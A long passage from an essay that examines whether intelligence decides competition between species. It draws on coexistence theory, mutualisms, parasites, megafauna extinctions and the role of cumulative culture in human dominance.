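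Lakes seem to break this rule. In 1961 the ecologist G. E. Hutchinson asked how dozens of species of phytoplankton (microscopic drifting algae) could share a lake with only a handful of limiting nutrients (Johnson and Hastings, 2022, *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*). One answer is that conditions in the lake keep changing. An alga that thrives in cold water and one that thrives in warm water may both need nitrogen, but they grow mostly at different times, so neither has time to eliminate the other.

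In *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, Peter Chesson distinguishes *niche overlap*, which is how much two species depend on the same resources, from *average fitness* (κ, or kappa). To calculate κ in his model, he takes the most food a species can harvest, subtracts the food it needs to keep its numbers steady, and divides the result by how strongly its growth responds to changes in the food supply.

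Intelligence is only one influence on κ. A cleverer animal may harvest more, but its brain also uses energy, so it needs more. A species could therefore be much more intelligent than its competitor but have little or no competitive advantage.

### The equations

The standard model of two competing species is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

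dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the population densities of the two species, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are their rates of change. r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per individual when both species are rare. Each α (alpha) measures how strongly individuals of one species slow growth. α₁₂ is the effect of species 2 on species 1, α₂₁ is the effect of species 1 on species 2, and α₁₁ and α₂₂ are the effects of each species on itself.

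The niche overlap, ρ (rho), and the fitness ratio, κ₁/κ₂, both come from these alphas:

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₁α₁₂)

An overlap of 0 means that the species don't compete, and an overlap of 1 means that they use resources in exactly the same way. A fitness ratio above 1 means that species 1 has the competitive edge. The two species coexist if

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

This condition comes from asking whether each species can recover when it is rare. Suppose species 1 has filled the habitat, at a density of 1/α₁₁, and only a few individuals of species 2 are left. Species 2 grows if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁, which means that members of species 1 limit each other's growth more than they limit the growth of species 2. Since α₂₁/α₁₁ equals ρ times κ₁/κ₂, species 2 recovers if κ₁/κ₂ is less than 1/ρ. The same reasoning with the species swapped gives the other half of the condition.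 The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in the condition, so in this model breeding faster affects how soon the outcome is reached but not which species survive.

In this example, species 1 has a fitness ratio of 1.5 over species 2. Both within-species effects are 1, so either species would reach a density of 1 alone.

| | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness ratio, κ₁/κ₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
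| Largest ratio that allows coexistence, 1/ρ | 2 | 1.25 |
| Effect of species 2 on species 1, α₁₂ | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| Effect of species 1 on species 2, α₂₁ | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Final density of species 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Final density of species 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

The stronger species has the same fitness advantage in both columns, but it eliminates the weaker one only when the overlap is high. With this advantage, exclusion begins once the overlap exceeds two thirds. At an overlap of 0.1, the stronger species would need to be ten times as fit as the weaker one to exclude it, while at 0.95 an advantage of just over 5 percent would be enough.

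The weaker species can be scarce even when the two coexist in this sense. If the overlap is 0.5 and the fitness ratio rises to 1.9, species 2 persists at about 7 percent of the density it would reach alone. This counts as stable because, as Johnson and Hastings point out, the theory assumes infinitely large populations, which can't die out by chance as small groups of released animals often do.

The model also allows a *priority effect*, in which the species that arrives first wins. If each species harms the other more than it harms itself, for instance because both release poisons, the overlap measure ρ goes above 1 and neither species can invade when rare. With a fitness ratio of 1.5 and ρ equal to 2, α₁₂ is 1.33 and α₂₁ is 3, so a small group of the stronger species would fail to establish itself in a habitat that the weaker one had already filled.

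### What real species do

Buche, Spaak and colleagues (2022), in *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups*, applied the theory to 953 pairs of species from 29 published papers. The pairs they predicted would coexist had larger niche differences than the other pairs, but not smaller fitness differences. If this holds generally, whether a weaker species survives alongside a stronger one depends more on how much they rely on the same resources than on how much stronger the competitor is.

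This result has two limitations. The researchers used short experiments to calculate which species would coexist, but did not observe the long-term outcome. They also studied only phytoplankton, bacteria, yeast and land plants, which don't have brains.

*Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* found the opposite pattern in an experiment with one yeast and one bacterium. Fitness differences between strains accounted for 48 percent of the variation in how strongly the pair coexisted, and niche differences for only 8.5 percent. This may be because strains of the same two species differ little in what they need, so fitness explains most of the variation that remains. The formula allows either factor to be decisive.

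Some evidence comes from animals with brains, although it is based on observed encounters rather than fitted equations. *Competition between sympatric wolf taxa* describes 82 encounters in central Ethiopia between Ethiopian wolves, which eat mostly rodents, and African wolves, which have a broader diet. The animals behaved aggressively in 94 percent of them. Ethiopian wolves dominated in intact habitat, and African wolves dominated where people and livestock had disturbed the land. African wolves were also more likely to win when they were in larger groups. Species alone did not determine the winner, and a difference in intelligence can't explain why the winner changed with habitat, because neither species' intelligence changed when it moved between habitats. As people and their herds spread, they bring the two wolves together more often and make it more likely that the African wolf will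 exclude the rarer Ethiopian wolf.

Johnson and Hastings warn that the inequality works only for two species. With three or more, ecologists have no simple condition for predicting which will survive. They also note that theorists have "ritually ignored" mutualism, even though it is common in nature.

### What keeps a stronger partner cooperative

A weaker partner in a mutualism may be protected if it provides something the stronger partner can't easily get elsewhere, if it can punish cheating, or if it can leave for another partner. It doesn't have to be the more intelligent partner to do any of these.

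The greater honeyguide, an African bird that leads people to bees' nests and eats the leftover wax, relies mainly on being useful to people. It attracts a person with a chattering call, and the person subdues the bees with smoke and opens the nest with an axe. *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* tested a call that honey-hunters in Mozambique use to summon the birds. Compared with other animal or human sounds of similar loudness, the call raised the chance that a bird would guide the hunter from about 33 to 66 percent, and the overall chance of finding a nest this way from 17 to 54 percent.

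People have trouble finding bees' nests without honeyguides, and honeyguides have almost no access to wax unless a person opens a nest, according to *Guides and cheats*. The cheats in the title are other honeyguides that eat wax after the person has gone, without having done any guiding.

Honeyguides occasionally lead people to snakes, and give the same call when they get close as they do near bees. In a traditional African story, a honeyguide that gets no wax takes revenge by leading the person to a dangerous animal next time, but *To Bees or Not to Bees* concludes that the real birds probably aren't punishing anyone. The bird's position therefore depends on people continuing to want wild honey. The partnership may have lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, as *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* suggests, but people can now buy sugar from a shop instead.

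Ethiopian wolves seem to benefit already from hunting among gelada monkeys, which makes them a different case from the one Brennan-Marquez used them to illustrate, where a stronger party spares a weaker one that might be useful. For *Solitary Ethiopian wolves increase predation success on rodents* (2015), Venkataraman, Kerby and colleagues watched wolves hunt among the monkeys for 2.7 hours and alone for 6.8 hours. The wolves succeeded in 67 percent of attempts among geladas (16 of 24) and 25 percent of attempts alone (15 of 61). The monkeys may flush rodents out of the grass or make it harder for the rodents to notice a wolf.

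The benefit may be smaller than those percentages suggest. On the seven occasions when the researchers could compare the same wolf with and without geladas, it caught about as many rodents per hour either way (10.3 and 12.0 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance). The wolf may benefit mainly by wasting less energy on failed attempts, but it is hard to be sure from so few hours of observation.

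Venkataraman and colleagues found no clear benefit to the geladas, and call the relationship commensal (one side gains and the other is unaffected) or weakly parasitic. The geladas mostly ignored the wolves, moving an average of 4 metres away. But they fled an average of 323 metres from domestic dogs, which killed three geladas in ten encounters. In more than eight years, researchers saw one wolf try to take a young gelada. Dozens of monkeys mobbed the wolf, which dropped the youngster unharmed and ran. An adult male gelada weighs about 19 kilograms, at least as much as a wolf. The wolves may therefore spare the geladas as much because geladas can fight back as because they are useful.

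### Cheating at the cleaning station

Cleaner fish illustrate all three kinds of protection. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish, called clients. Some clients could eat the cleaner, but the cleaner can also cheat by eating the client's protective mucus, which it prefers to the parasites. The client jolts when the cleaner bites its mucus, so researchers can count how often cleaners cheat. They have many interactions to observe, since a single rabbitfish visits cleaners an average of 144 times a day, according to *Arginine Vasotocin Regulation of Interspecific Cooperative Behaviour in a Cleaner Fish*.

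When a cleaner bites them, clients that can reach several cleaning stations typically swim off, while those with only one station in range typically chase the cleaner. Clients also watch how a cleaner treats others. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* describes an experiment in which clients spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating than near one that wasn't interacting with a client.

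These responses work partly because cleaners can learn from them. In experiments, researchers replace the client with a plastic plate of food. Prawn, which cleaners prefer, stands in for mucus, and flakes stand in for parasites. In *The interplay between satiation and temptation*, they took the plate away whenever a fish ate prawn, which taught the fish that it would get more food by eating what it liked less. In *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, young cleaners learned by watching plates flee from or chase an adult that cheated. The cleaner's ability to learn makes it easier to control here, because a fish that couldn't connect the bite with the loss of its meal would go on biting.

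*Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* reports that cleaner fish cheat less towards the end of a visit, even though they have fewer parasites left to eat by then. The paper also explains why a client's threat to leave is sometimes weak. A client with many parasites has the most to gain from staying, so it has a reason to tolerate some bites that a healthier fish wouldn't.

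### Who gets the larger share

Even in a mutualism, where both species gain, one may gain far more. In *The Red King Effect*, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann modeled how this happens and found that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the better deal. The name refers to the older Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species must keep evolving just to keep up with their enemies.

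Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, restate the model. Individuals of two species meet in pairs, and each is either generous or selfish. At least one of them must be generous to produce any benefit. With a benefit of 2 for each partner and a total cost of 1, which generous partners split, an individual's payoffs are:

| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
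|---|---|---|
| Individual is generous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Individual is selfish | 2 | 0 |

Selfishness is the better strategy when more than two thirds of the other species are generous; otherwise generosity is. Natural selection eventually makes one species entirely selfish and the other entirely generous. Which species becomes selfish depends on how generous each is at the start and how fast each evolves.

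Suppose both species start out mostly selfish. Selection then favours generosity in both, and the faster-evolving species passes the two-thirds mark first. After that, the slower species does better by exploiting its generous partner, so selection drives it back towards selfishness and the faster species ends up worse off. A species that hardly evolves gets the better outcome from two thirds of all possible starting mixtures, compared with half when the two evolve equally fast.

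Bergstrom and Lachmann explain in a book chapter, also called *The Red King Effect*, that slow evolution "ties the hands" of a species, so it can commit to threats. It is like two drivers racing towards each other when one throws her steering wheel out of the window. The other has to swerve because he is the only one who still can. *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2004) reached a similar result with a different game, in which the fast-adapting species becomes highly cooperative and the slow one gives little back.

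Gokhale and Traulsen show that the slower species' advantage reverses when many individuals interact at once. If the share of generous individuals in both species starts above a certain threshold, selfishness pays in both, and the faster species becomes selfish first. When individuals interact in pairs, the threshold is two thirds, so few starting mixtures favor the faster species. In groups of 20 it falls to about 6 percent, so nearly all of them do, and the faster species usually wins. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also switch the advantage from one species to the other.

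The species in these models don't reason, so the models can't show how an intelligent species would bargain. It might foresee that its ability to adapt would put it at a disadvantage, and commit first to not giving way. But the models do undermine the assumption that the faster learner must get the better terms, because a species that can adapt can also give way.

### Domestication

By the measures ecologists use, cattle are one of the most successful mammals in history, with a population of about 1.5 billion. People bred them in these numbers but eliminated their wild ancestor, the aurochs, which died out in Poland in 1627. In population terms, the domesticated lineage did far better than the one that stayed wild.

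Farmers, however, control almost everything about a cow's life, including when it ends. She can't leave for another partner, and kicking won't get her better treatment. Of the three protections a weaker partner can have, she has only usefulness, which protects the herd rather than the individual cow. The equations of coexistence theory track population density, so they can predict whether a species will persist but not who controls its members' lives.

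Domestication doesn't require a cognitive advantage either. Leafcutter ants grow a fungus in underground gardens, feed it chopped leaves and weed out moulds. A queen founding a new colony takes a piece of the fungus with her. The ants' ancestors began farming fungi tens of millions of years before people planted wheat. Some ants also guard aphids from predators and drink the sugary liquid the aphids produce. But people domesticated dozens of species within a few thousand years, while ants had to evolve each arrangement.

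### Simple organisms that exploit cleverer ones

Parasites are the clearest exceptions to the rule that the smarter party prevails. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* infects carpenter ants. An infected ant leaves its nest and its usual trails, climbs a plant, bites into a leaf or twig and dies there. A stalk grows out of its head and drops spores on the ground where other ants walk. In a forest in Thailand, biologists found the dead ants clamped to the undersides of leaves, on average about 25 centimetres above the ground, where the air was cool and humid. When the biologists moved some bodies to the canopy or the forest floor, the fungus failed to develop normally.

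The fungus has no nervous system. Researchers who examined infected ants under a microscope found fungal cells throughout the muscles but not inside the brain. The fungus may control the ant partly by acting directly on its muscles and partly through chemicals that reach the brain. This control is nearly complete, but it works on one ant at a time. The colony usually survives, and the fungus depends on it for new hosts.

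Evidence is mixed for the popular claim that *Toxoplasma* steers rodents toward cats. This single-celled parasite can infect almost any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats, so it benefits if a cat eats its host. In several experiments, infected rats and mice lost their normal fear of the smell of cats, but other experiments found weak effects or none. In one more recent experiment, infected mice became less anxious in general and also lost their fear of predators that are no use to the parasite. That looks more like a side effect of brain inflammation than a specific effect on the fear of cats. We also lack good evidence that cats in the wild catch infected rodents more often than uninfected ones, so we can't say how much the parasite gains.

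In Yellowstone National Park, researchers tested blood from 229 grey wolves, collected over about 25 years, for the parasite Toxoplasma gondii. They estimated that infected wolves were 11 times as likely as uninfected ones to leave their pack and 46 times as likely to become a pack leader. Such large estimates from so few animals call for caution. Infection may make wolves bolder, but bolder wolves may also be infected more often because they spend more time on land used by cougars, which spread the parasite. Even if infection does help wolves become pack leaders, that wouldn't show that the parasite had defeated them.

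Around a quarter to a third of all people carry *Toxoplasma*, but there is little evidence that it controls their behavior. Researchers who had followed over 800 people since birth in Dunedin, New Zealand, found hardly any link between infection and personality or poor impulse control, although newspapers have blamed *Toxoplasma* for problems ranging from car crashes to reckless investments. Infection can still cause serious illness, especially in unborn babies and people with weak immune systems.

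Cuckoos exploit other birds' drive to feed their young. One begging cuckoo chick sounds like a whole brood of hungry reed warblers, and it grows to several times the combined weight of its two foster parents. Cuckoo species that lay in other birds' nests tend to have smaller brains for their size than those that raise their own young, so exploiting a host apparently doesn't take much intelligence once the behavior has evolved.

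### How a specialist beats a generalist

A parasite doesn't need to understand its host, because natural selection has already equipped it to exploit that host. Every living cuckoo descends from an unbroken line of cuckoos that fooled their foster parents. But most reed warblers have ancestors that seldom met a cuckoo, so selection has acted much more strongly on the cuckoo's egg than on the warbler's tendency to reject it. Rejecting eggs is also risky, because a warbler sometimes throws out her own.

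Fast reproduction can add to this advantage. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes could pass through more than 650,000 generations in one human generation of about 25 years, although real infections grow much more slowly. New mutations arise in each generation, and the few that get past the host's defences multiply. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes the result of such contests as continual evolution that leaves each side, on average, no fitter than before. A host that breeds slowly has to keep up in some other way. Vertebrates do this partly with immune systems that produce and select new antibodies within days, also by trial and error and without the host being aware of it.

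General intelligence has the advantage when a problem is new, or when solving it takes several steps that are useless on their own. People eradicated smallpox within two centuries of the first vaccine, a short time in evolutionary terms. The virus could not evade a worldwide campaign that tracked down its last hosts, and it had no animal population in which to survive. Malaria parasites have survived, partly because they keep evolving resistance to drugs.

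Parasites therefore show that a much simpler organism can control a more intelligent one, but that control depends on a long history with a particular host. The strain of *Ophiocordyceps* that steers one species of ant often can't steer a closely related one. A party that meets a more intelligent rival for the first time has no such history, so it can't easily do what parasites do. Disease can still decide a contest between groups that have just met, as it often did in human conquests, but it does so by killing people rather than steering them.

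### Rivals that change their own niche

The worked example treated the overlap as fixed. That simplification is reasonable for warblers or algae, whose needs change slowly, but poor for a competitor that can invent new ways to use its environment. Suppose the stronger species learns to eat the foods its neighbour depends on, and the overlap rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The neighbour's density then falls from 0.33 to zero, even though the neighbour itself has not changed and the fitness ratio is still 1.5.

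For a long time, farmers had little use for the American tallgrass prairie because its dense roots made the soil hard to farm. After the steel plough came into use in the 1830s, the same ground became some of the best cropland in the world. Settlers now needed the same soil as the grassland's plants and insects, and Iowa lost more than 99 percent of its prairie.

Ecologists study organisms that alter their surroundings, such as beavers. *Environmental engineering is an emergent feature of diverse ecosystems* (2017) models communities in which species change the environment for one another, and finds that fewer species survive as their resource use overlaps more. But the modellers set this overlap by choosing how many resources each species can use, and no species in the model later discovers a new resource and starts taking it from the others.

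Such a discovery can also reduce overlap. A farmer who gets twice as much grain from each field could feed the same number of people from half the land and let the rest return to prairie. But higher yields also make it more profitable to plough more land, so whether any land returns to prairie depends on how much grain people want.

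## Was it intelligence or shared knowledge that gave humans power over other species?

Farmers took over the tallgrass prairie because they had a better plough, not because they were cleverer than the farmers who had failed to plough it. Human power over other species may have grown mostly in this way, through tools and know-how that people inherit from one another. The history of humans and animals is the only case that confirms the second species argument, and if human power did grow this way, that history is weaker evidence about raw intelligence than the argument assumes.

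### The disappearance of the largest animals

Over the last 50,000 years or so, most of the world's largest land animals died out, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. On the continents, very few mammals under 10 kilograms disappeared. No other wave of extinctions in the past 66 million years was so concentrated among large animals.

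Most of Australia's extinctions came between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, and those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar's giant animals survived until about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand's until about 600 years ago. Where no earlier human species had lived, the well-dated extinctions all happened around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*.

The main rival explanation for the extinctions is climate, since the last ice age brought large swings in temperature and then ended. Svenning and colleagues argue that earlier ice ages were just as severe but didn't cause similar extinctions. Elephants and their relatives had lived through many such swings, over 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America, before they vanished from both. Most of the extinct species also lived in temperate or tropical places, and many could eat a wide range of foods. Spores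 from fungi that grow on dung give a rough record of how many large plant-eaters were around. In Australia, these spores became scarce about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly stable.

Critics point out that there is little direct evidence of hunting. The archaeologists Donald Grayson and David Meltzer accept such evidence for only five of the 37 groups of large mammals that North America lost, and nobody has found a kill site in Australia. Svenning and colleagues reply that few such sites would survive for so long. They admit that the subject remains controversial and that the mechanism is less clear than the link with humans. But the worldwide pattern is hard to explain without people, because the extinctions in Australia, America and New Zealand followed the order in which people arrived, and changes in climate didn't.

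Hunters could have caused these extinctions without killing many animals at a time. Suppose a region holds 100,000 large animals whose births exceed natural deaths by 2 percent a year, and hunters kill 3 percent a year. The population then shrinks by 1 percent a year, halving in 69 years and falling below ten animals after about 920. Over a 30-year career, a hunter would see about a quarter of the animals disappear and might blame bad luck. Such a gradual decline fits the evidence better than the old idea of a rapid "blitzkrieg", since kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years. People could therefore eliminate a species without wanting to, or even knowing that they had.

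### Prey that had never met people

Africa and southern Asia, where humans and their relatives had lived longest, lost far fewer species than Australia or the Americas. The usual explanation is that African animals had time to adapt as humans slowly became better hunters, while animals elsewhere met skilled hunters suddenly. The last Steller's sea cows, relatives of the manatee that could weigh several tonnes, lived around North Pacific islands with no permanent inhabitants. They let people in boats come close enough to harpoon them. European sailors first encountered them in 1741, and they were extinct by about 1768.

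Animals can learn to fear a new predator, but they have to survive the first encounters. When wolves and grizzly bears returned to parts of the Rocky Mountains, Joel Berger and colleagues found that moose there had lost their wariness, and the predators killed some of them easily. Mothers that lost calves to wolves soon became much more alert. A moose can have another calf the next year, but an elephant is pregnant for almost two years and usually has one calf at a time, so an elephant population can survive fewer such losses while it learns.

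Svenning and colleagues say it is unclear what form the adaptation in Africa took. Animals there may have become warier, or the slow and vulnerable species may have died out much earlier, leaving ones that could cope with hunters. Parasites and diseases that had evolved alongside people in Africa may also have held them back. Whichever explanation is right, humans had very different effects on their prey depending on the history they shared with it.

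### Big brains and missing carnivores

*Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) analysed fossils of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. Over that period, the brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) grew from under 500 cubic centimetres to about 1,500. The extinction rate of carnivores over 21 kilograms rose as hominin brains grew, while the rate for smaller carnivores stayed the same. Extinctions that kept pace with brain growth would be unusually direct evidence for link 1, and this finding comes close to that.

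Forest cover explained the extinctions about as well as brain size did. Forest cover and brain size had changed almost in step (R² = 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match), so researchers couldn't tell from the fossils alone which factor mattered. Faurby and colleagues therefore studied where large carnivores live in Africa today and used the pattern to predict how past changes in climate and vegetation should have affected them. The predicted share of large species among carnivores hardly changed over the four million years, but the real share fell steadily. In North America, which had no hominins for nearly all of this period, the share rose slightly even though forests were shrinking worldwide.

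This is decent evidence against forest cover as the cause of the extinctions, but it doesn't show that bigger brains were the cause. Hominins also acquired better tools and became better at travelling long distances, and anything that rose steadily for four million years would match the extinctions. For the early losses, Faurby and colleagues favour the explanation that hominins stole predators' food. They may have driven predators off their kills, perhaps by waving thorny branches, which requires some intelligence but also a group.

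Humans' power over other species could also have partly driven the growth of their intelligence. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) use as their main example the hypothesis that human ancestors kept making food harder to get by depleting the largest prey, which favoured further changes, including bigger brains. But in *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens*, Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2020) find "no compelling empirical evidence" that hominins reduced Africa's animal diversity before *Homo sapiens*, and they attribute claims to the contrary to problematic analysis of the data.

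Evidence from islands also suggests that large-brained hunters were not enough by themselves to wipe out an island's animals. The American Museum of Natural History describes a worldwide survey of islands where early humans and their relatives lived. The evidence that these early inhabitants caused many extinctions was "mostly poor to nonexistent". Ross MacPhee, one of the researchers, blames later losses on practices such as overhunting.

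### What the world's mammals weigh

The scale of human power today is easier to measure. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) adds up the weight of all living mammals, about 1.1 billion tonnes. People make up 36 percent of it, and livestock and pets 59 percent. Wild mammals, including whales, make up only 5 percent, and those that live on land weigh about as much as the world's dogs.

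Most of the shift is recent. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where much of the work was done, estimates that wild mammals now weigh 60 million tonnes.

These estimates are rough. Luca Santini and colleagues used local counts to calculate that 158 wild land species alone weigh 55 million tonnes, while the original estimate for all such species was about 20 million. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) object in *Reply to Santini et al* that researchers tend to count animals where they are plentiful. Santini's method would give 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every Australian. But even 55 million tonnes is only about a seventh of the combined weight of all people.

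The weight figures reflect who decides how land is used. They don't measure each species' power, since cattle together weigh slightly more than people do. People turned forests into pasture, made fertiliser from natural gas and bred crops that yield far more than wild plants. These changes let them feed many more large animals than the land had fed before, nearly all of them animals that people chose.

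### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich attribute human power mainly to cumulative culture, in which knowledge and tools build up over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes how this process can produce excellent results from fairly weak individual intelligence. Many people try small changes, others copy the ones that seem to work, and the next generation starts from there. Even simple tools such as the paper clip and the dinner fork developed through a series of worse versions.

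People may not need to understand why a method works, and sometimes they do better to trust tradition than to think for themselves. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by soaking and toasting it at length. Even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over many years. A clever cook who noticed that the bitterness was gone halfway through might sensibly skip the remaining steps, which would slowly poison her family.

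Henrich and Boyd also draw evidence from the history of exploration. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition beside Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The Yandruwandha had shown them nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. But nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers apparently didn't prepare it in the way that made it safe. They grew weaker while eating large amounts of it. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

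In the Arctic, Sir John Franklin's two ships became trapped in ice near King William Island in 1846, and all 129 members of his expedition died. The Netsilik Inuit raised families in the same region. Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island, learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel, and came to no harm. This comparison is less clear-cut than the Australian one, because about a hundred men were trying to live on land that supported small, scattered groups, and even expert hunters might have struggled to feed them.

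In both cases, explorers died because they lacked knowledge that the local people had. The two groups belonged to the same species and presumably had similar natural ability, so the comparison shows how much knowledge matters when everyone is intelligent. Testing whether intelligence matters requires giving another species access to human knowledge. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes did this by raising a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child. After years of training, she could say about four words and could use very little of the human culture around her.

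### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, tried to find out which abilities Viki was missing. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who couldn't read and hadn't started school. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool. Others were social, such as following a pointing finger or copying a solution.

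The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 percent of the physical tests right. The children scored about 74 percent on the social tests, while both ape species scored about 35 percent. If humans were only more intelligent in general, the children should have done better on both kinds of test. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from other people, which children then use to acquire other skills.

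Critics pointed out that a human ran all the tests. The children were dealing with their own species, usually with a parent beside them, while the apes had to read the gestures of another species. That could explain part of the gap on the social tests, but hardly the equal scores on the physical ones. A bigger problem is that the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers whose brains had years of growth ahead. Equal scores at those ages don't mean that adults of the two species would be equal at physical reasoning, and they plainly aren't. But adult humans have had decades of culture, so comparing adults can't separate the effects of intelligence from those of shared knowledge either.

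Later research complicates the division between physical and social skills. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well as apes on tests of this kind. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, children sometimes outperform chimpanzees on physical tasks too, and are better at dropping a learned solution when a more efficient one appears. That looks like ordinary flexible intelligence. The paper also reports that apes watching someone use a tool attend mainly to the result, while children also copy the actions.

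### The lost tools of Tasmania

If power comes from shared knowledge, a group that becomes small and isolated should lose some of that power, however intelligent its members are. Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and the remains of fish meals from earlier periods, but by the time Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians no longer made bone tools or ate scaly fish. Henrich explained this loss without assuming any difference in ability, whereas some earlier writers had attributed it to mental decline.

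In his model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and surpass it. A bigger group has more learners and so more lucky ones. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much copies vary. Suppose a complicated skill has α = 9 and β = 1. With 10,000 learners, average skill rises by 0.79 each generation. With 4,000 it falls by 0.13, because this skill needs about 4,550 learners to hold steady. A simpler skill with α = 5 needs only about 83. The model therefore predicts that an isolated group will keep its simple tools and gradually lose its difficult ones.

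Tasmanians may have given up fishing and bone points because they no longer needed them, rather than because their population was too small to preserve the skills. Seals and shellfish may have provided more food for the effort than fish did, and a warmer climate may have reduced the need for clothing sewn with bone points. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues argued in 2016 that archaeological evidence gives little support to the claim that population size explains how complex a culture is. Dwight Read found that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on how harsh and risky the environment is.

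Tasmania is too ambiguous a case to prove that larger populations keep knowledge better, but there is stronger evidence elsewhere. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people learn to build a virtual fishing net by watching earlier players, and the larger groups kept the difficult design better. Ten islands and a computer game don't settle the matter, but living in a larger group probably does help people keep what they know.

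### A long wait for power

The timing is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on individual intelligence, as it was with the threshold reply. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, point out that people were "rather ordinary, even rare, organisms" for most of the roughly 300,000 years since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Brains had reached roughly their modern size at the start of this period. Ben-Dor and Barkai note that, if anything, brains have shrunk slightly since the end of the last ice age. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, give these estimates of how the population changed.

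| When | People | Largest city |
|---|---|---|
| About 70,000 years ago | 2 million | none |
| About 10,000 years ago | 4.4 million | 1,000 |
| About 220 years ago | 990 million | 1 million |
| Today | 8 billion | 25 million |

The human population grew about 1,800-fold in the last 10,000 years, without any known increase in brain size. Richerson and colleagues attribute the accelerating growth to feedback, in which more people produce more inventions, which in turn make it possible to feed more people. If doubling the population also doubles its yearly growth rate, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so growth can be slow for thousands of years and then become extremely fast. They also credit the steadier climate of the last 11,700 years, which made farming practical. Better methods give farmers more crops but cause hunters to run out of prey.

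Defenders of individual intelligence can argue that human thinking improved without an increase in brain size. Simon Neubauer and colleagues found in 2018 that the human brain took on its present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so important changes in thinking could have come late. Some researchers have also proposed that a chance mutation made humans more creative around 50,000 years ago. Richerson and colleagues object that Neanderthal culture seems to have started changing faster at about the same time, and Neanderthals wouldn't have shared the mutation. Either proposal might help explain the spread out of Africa, but neither explains most of the growth in human power, which took place in the past 10,000 years.

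### What the two accounts still disagree about

Chimpanzees have had as long as people to accumulate knowledge. They learn from one another, and groups differ in the tools they use, but little of this knowledge builds up over generations. Cumulative culture therefore seems to need a mental capacity that other apes lack. Boyd and his colleagues also write that large brains "appear to be necessary" for it. Steven Pinker and other supporters of the rival account, usually called the cognitive niche, argue that people succeed mainly by thinking up solutions on the spot, but they also give language and cooperation important roles.

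Human cognition is necessary on both accounts, but they differ on what kind. On the cultural account, evolution mainly improved people's ability to learn from others, by copying accurately and choosing whom to copy. On the cognitive account, it mainly improved their reasoning about causes, and culture is a product of that reasoning combined with language.

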